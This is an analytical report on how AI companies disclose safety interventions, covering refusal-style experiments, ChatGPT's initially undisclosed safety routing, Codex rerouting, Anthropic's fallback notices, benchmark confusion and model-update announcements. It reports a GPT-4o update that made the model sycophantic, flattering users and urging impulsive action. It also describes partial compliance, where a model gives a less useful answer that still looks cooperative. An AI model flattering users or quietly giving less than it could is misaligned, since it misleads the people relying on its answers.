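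Participants rated each reply immediately, on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and transparency. They preferred full answers, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and rated direct refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as direct refusal on every positive measure. Giving a reason for a refusal also reduced the drop somewhat, especially for transparency, but less than partial compliance did.

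Participants' motives explained almost none of the variation in their ratings. How well the reply matched their expectations explained the most, but they rated that match in the same survey as their satisfaction, so the two ratings were likely to be correlated. However, participants reacted worse to a refusal when their motive was malicious than when it was innocent, so wrongly refused users weren't the most annoyed.

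These results complicate the case for visible interventions, because partial compliance closely resembles a hidden safeguard. Fable 5's original restriction on AI development also produced an answer that looked cooperative but was less useful than it could have been. Participants rated partial compliance as more transparent than a direct refusal, although only the direct refusal made it explicit that they had been refused. Transparency ratings therefore seem to measure how open a reply feels rather than how much the user learns about what happened.

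Participants also never had to use the answers. The engineer with the stalled training run might have rated a vague reply highly too, then spent a week acting on it. A provider that chose its refusal style by satisfaction scores could end up hiding its refusals unintentionally.

One compromise is to give the partial answer and say that something is missing. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Redirection comes closest, because it openly declines the request and then offers something else. People liked it less than partial compliance. The open refusal may be part of the reason, but the two styles also gave different information.

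In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The new style, "safe completion", was meant to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and more transparent. Judging by this experiment, users may well find such replies more helpful, but the replies are more transparent only if they mention what they leave out.

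The experiment used single exchanges and imagined motives. Someone who has had full answers from the same chatbot for a year might notice a vague one and wonder what had changed, but a participant using a chatbot for the first time has no earlier answers to compare it with.

### Telling people that a system has changed

People are poor at noticing updates on their own. In the face-recognition experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, participants who were looking for a change of model did no better than chance. An announcement therefore gives users information they would probably miss otherwise.

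Telling users about an intervention may also restore their trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves as finding that merely telling users a model had been updated could help repair their trust after failures. This is good for calibration if the update fixed the fault, but otherwise the message would restore unwarranted trust.

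In their own experiment, Solomon and colleagues asked people to train a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The software then replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made versions best fitted the corrections. This happened five times, and some replacements were worse than the agent they replaced.

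The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group of 69 got only a text notice that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side, after a warning that updates could make the agent worse, and chose which version to keep. They differed in what they watched:

| Group | Board used for the comparison |
|---|---|
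| Same context | The board the participant had just corrected |
| Random context | A board chosen at random |
| Salient contrast | The board on which the two versions' scores differed most |

When an update had failed to improve the agent overall, the salient-contrast group picked the better version 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for the same-context group. The same-context group accepted most of the bad updates, even though they had been warned and had seen both versions play.

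The salient-contrast group also ended with the best agents, averaging 9.77 compared with 8.11 for the group that got only a notice. That gap is hard to interpret because the notice-only group could not reject an update. Every group got a notice, so the experiment can't show whether a notice alone is better than none.

It can be reasonable to assume that an update is an improvement. In the notice-only group, 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. Participants may also have trusted the updates more because their own corrections had prompted them. But Wang and Yin's participants, who had no part in the updates they saw, tended to think that a bigger change in the explanations meant a more accurate system. A provider that announces an update and says nothing else may lead people to trust the new version more without giving them a reason to.

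People were about equally satisfied with all the side-by-side demonstrations. The same-context group felt most strongly that they could see how their corrections had changed the agent, but they were much worse than the salient-contrast group at spotting a bad update. As with refusals, how much people liked something poorly predicted whether it helped them judge the system.

A chatbot provider could borrow the salient-contrast method by publishing a few ordinary messages that the old and new versions answer most differently, along with both replies. The user who talks to a chatbot most evenings would find it far more useful to see how each version replies to an account of a bad day than to read that the new one has a better tone. A provider that compares versions on a fixed set of requests, as *RADE* proposes, already has the material. It would have to leave out examples that would help people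 get around a safeguard, but few changes of tone would produce such examples.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

Neither experiment involved a chatbot that switches models in the middle of a conversation. ChatGPT began doing this in emotional conversations in September 2025, at first without telling the user.

OpenAI had already had trouble with switching between models. On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's launch, Altman wrote that the software choosing between models had been broken for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Disappointed users had no way to tell whether the problem was the software or the model itself. In the same post, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

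OpenAI announced the safety routing in advance. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, posted on 2 September 2025, said the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to The Decoder, the post described the system as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

Users discovered the system before OpenAI announced it. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au) dates the discovery to 27 September, when a post on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it had begun testing a safety routing system. In the statement, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, Turley wrote that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on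 "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system routed each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

"Sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress. The Decoder reports that, in one user's tests, ChatGPT often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Other users reported similar results. These tests were informal, but Turley's own description was also broader than the September announcement. Someone who had read that announcement had no reason to expect a switch after complaining about work.

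Having to ask was a serious weakness, because people ask which model is answering only if they already suspect a switch, and those who don't suspect one most need to know. The system also chose a model for each message, including the message "Which model are you?" ChatGPT could truthfully name the model answering that question, but a different model might have written the puzzling reply. The question might even have caused a switch, if the system treated it like the questions about persona.

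Many of the complaints came from people who paid to choose their model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who objected to "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off.

On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond to distress as well as its slower model, GPT-5 Thinking, did. ChatGPT would now send such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model that doesn't reason. This probably made the replies faster, but OpenAI still named the model only "when asked".

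By November, at least some of these replies carried a label. When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users complained that they had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 but got answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", according to The Decoder. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Users said they had been switched to another model after venting about work, and after fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. They asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn the router off. OpenAI answered few questions, but said it had "a lot of feedback to work on".

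The labels didn't satisfy these users, who objected to being overridden whether or not they were told. But the labels did make their complaints more precise. In September, users had to study technical data to show that a switch had occurred, while in November they could point to the reply and to the message that seemed to have triggered the switch. This detail can also help the provider find false positives.

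The label's effect on everyone else is less clear. The Reddit commenters were unusually keen users, and most users don't know the difference between ChatGPT's models. Someone who doesn't know what "5.1 thinking mini" is could learn from the label that something had changed, but not why, or whether to treat the reply differently.

### Codex and OpenAI's safety checks

OpenAI repeated part of this sequence with programmers when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. The same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that classifiers that detect suspicious activity might affect legitimate security work while the company adjusted them. It did not mention that flagged users might get a different model.

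In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that the company was taking away access through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The user quoted an OpenAI article with instructions for regaining access by verifying one's identity. According to the article, OpenAI planned to add notices to all its Codex apps to tell people when it was rerouting them, so the rerouting had begun before the notices were ready. The thread does not show how many people OpenAI wrongly flagged or how soon the notices arrived.

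Without notices, users had to guess. The same user suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on its customers. Another found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day demand was the cause. Either could have been right, but neither user could check. For software using its API, OpenAI planned to send a clearer signal by returning an error with the code "cyber_policy" when it blocked a request.

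OpenAI changed this design for GPT-5.6. When a request to an affected model needs a further check, Codex displays a message that the check may take extra time. The user can wait or send the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". If the request fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

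This is a large improvement on February, because the user now decides whether to accept a weaker model. But the promise applies only to the button for retrying with a faster model and doesn't cover the routing of emotional conversations.

The message can also mislead people about the cause of the check. It refers to "this request" even when OpenAI is checking everything from the account because of earlier activity, which may have been in Codex rather than ChatGPT. A programmer who spent the morning testing a company's defences in Codex, then asked ChatGPT for a recipe and saw the message, could easily conclude that something about the recipe was risky. Adding that the check was due to recent activity on the account would prevent this.

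Notices also let users appeal. To report a mistaken block, users need to give OpenAI the exact message they received, the time and the model, which would be hard if they had seen only an unusually poor answer. Clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't lift the checks on an account. For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes restrictions that last seven days unless support staff restore access sooner. A developer who has not given each customer a separate identifier may lose access for the whole organisation because of one person's requests.

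### How Anthropic labels a fallback

When Anthropic automatically switches models, users see a notice in the conversation and the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The model menu then stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

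| Intervention | What the user saw | Who chose the other model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's routing, September 2025 | Nothing, unless the user asked | OpenAI, separately for each message |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Nothing at first | OpenAI, until it restored access |
| Safety checks for GPT-5.6 | A message while the check ran | The user, by choosing a faster model |
| Fable 5 fallback | A notice and the model's name | Anthropic, unless the user had turned switching off |

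Keeping the fallback model for the whole conversation may give users weaker answers to later questions that Fable 5 would have handled, but it makes the system easier to follow. A Fable 5 user has to adjust their trust only once, at a marked point, and can undo the switch, whereas users of ChatGPT's routing would have had to adjust their trust from one message to the next.

Even this notice leaves out what set off the classifier. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so they can flag text that the user didn't type. If someone asks Fable 5 to summarise a long report, a paragraph on toxins in the report might trigger a fallback. The user would learn from the notice which model wrote the summary, but could still wrongly conclude that Fable 5 avoids summaries. If the user switches back to Fable 5, the same text may trigger another fallback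 because it is still in the conversation.

Developers get slightly more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal that includes a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and a short explanation. Both are blank if the refusal doesn't fit a named category. People using an app built on Claude see this information only if its developer chooses to display it.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude has written anything, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This partly answers the objection that visible notices make a safeguard easy to probe, because each attempt costs money. The charge applies to biology, AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, the categories in which Anthropic measures the fewest false positives. Users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake in those categories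 also pay.

### When a visible fallback confuses the testers

A switch between models that is obvious to a person may be missing from the data a program collects. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell which model they were measuring when Fable 5 launched. Some used Claude Code, which recorded each switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Testers had to search the logs to separate the two.

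Evaluators also had to decide whether a Fable 5 score should measure what the model can do or what a customer gets, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, chose to measure what a customer gets. About 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index had fallen back to Opus 4.8, and the firm included those answers in Fable 5's score.

Vals AI, another testing company, published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback answers included and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14 and 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and the rank from second to 94th. The difference of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Opus 4.8 gave about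 40 per cent of the correct answers in the higher score.

The overall index would hardly mislead an ordinary customer who read nothing else, but the GPQA score would badly mislead a chemist who used it to choose a model, because Opus 4.8 would be answering many of the questions.

Developers who use Anthropic's API can also miss switches to a fallback model. After a conversation has fallen back once, the API may send later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies don't contain the usual marker for a switch, because no model has refused the message. Each reply still includes the name of the model that wrote it, but software that looks only for the marker will undercount the fallback model's answers.

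### The promise to announce even subtle changes

OpenAI made its clearest promise to announce updates after releasing one without an announcement. That update, released between 24 and 25 April 2025, made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

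OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

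OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". On 2 May, it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

An announcement on 24 April would have told users that the model had changed that week, though it could not have warned them about sycophancy, because OpenAI had not recognised the problem. Users who noticed the chatbot's new enthusiasm would have had a likely explanation for it, which would have been useful to someone deciding whether to act on its praise of a risky plan.

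Later in the same post, OpenAI made the promise more cautiously, saying it would "try to communicate" even subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. To do this, OpenAI has to judge in advance which changes are meaningful, and it had just got such a judgement wrong.

### Whether the release notes keep it

OpenAI now announces many small changes. Its 2026 model release notes include a January edit to GPT-5.2's personality instructions and a March update that reduced teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3's replies. Before May 2025, it might well have considered such changes too subtle to mention.

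The record has gaps, however. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI wrote in the notes that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier, because its monitoring had detected more content flags. The same page has no entry for that release, so a reader would have learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it.

In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's working time in one setting and deliberately cut it in two others. It listed none of these changes until it corrected the mistake on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who relied on the model for difficult questions could have been getting less careful answers without knowing why.

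The notes also had no entry for safety routing when it began in September 2025. The first entry appeared on 3 October, after users had discovered the routing. Turley had called the system a test, and companies commonly test changes on some users before deciding whether to release them. A promise to announce updates may not cover such tests, even though the users in them already have a different system.

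Some announcements are hard to find. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant arrived on 5 May 2026 and that OpenAI adjusted it at least twice. By August, the model release notes listed the first adjustment, from 28 May, but not the model's arrival or the later adjustment. OpenAI had made the later change public, and it also keeps separate release notes for ChatGPT as a product. But a user who notices a change shouldn't have to search several places to find out whether it was real.

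The promise to explain known limitations has been kept least well. The notes for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode had a section on limitations, which warned of unexpected variations in tone and occasional sounds resembling adverts. The 2026 notes for small updates to text models have no such section, and describe replies as "more natural" or "more measured and grounded". The closest they come to mentioning a drawback is the May notice that GPT-5.5 Instant would lose canvas, an editing tool. Since people already tend to assume that an update is an improvement, notes that list only improvements are likely to make calibration worse.

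OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* is more candid about the effect on users. It acknowledges that even subtle changes can disrupt people's work or their experience of a conversation. It directs those who are upset to sources of support but doesn't promise any notice of changes.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of a change to Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026, with enough detail for users to adjust their expectations. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that retrained classifiers had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. It listed subjects that users could now expect Fable 5 to handle, such as lab results and symptoms, and others that would still trigger a fallback, such as virology and toxicology. It also explained why the original classifier had been so broad and acknowledged that some harmless requests would still trigger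 the new one.

Anthropic also announced a stricter safeguard when it brought Fable 5 back after the export-control suspension, although companies have more reason to publicise safeguards that have become less annoying. It said that a new classifier would block a technique for getting past its cybersecurity safeguards, and that users would get a notice whenever the classifier blocked a request.

### Rules for models and promises by companies

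Both companies publish principles that favour openness, but these mainly concern how a model should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) organises the company's guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as a model being truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the text similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice.

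Users could still be misled even if every model in ChatGPT followed that principle. In September 2025, software outside the models decided which one would answer, so the safety model could answer every question truthfully while the user still believed GPT-4o was replying. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to make clear where it is falling short, but this has the same limitation because Claude doesn't control the classifiers or what the app displays.

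Users therefore also need promises about the whole product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* comes closer to this by stating that "All fallbacks are transparent", meaning that users will see a notice and the name of the model that answered. Anthropic's apps appear to be designed this way. But the statement covers only switches between models, so a long-term user would not learn from these notices that Anthropic had retrained a model or rewritten its instructions overnight.
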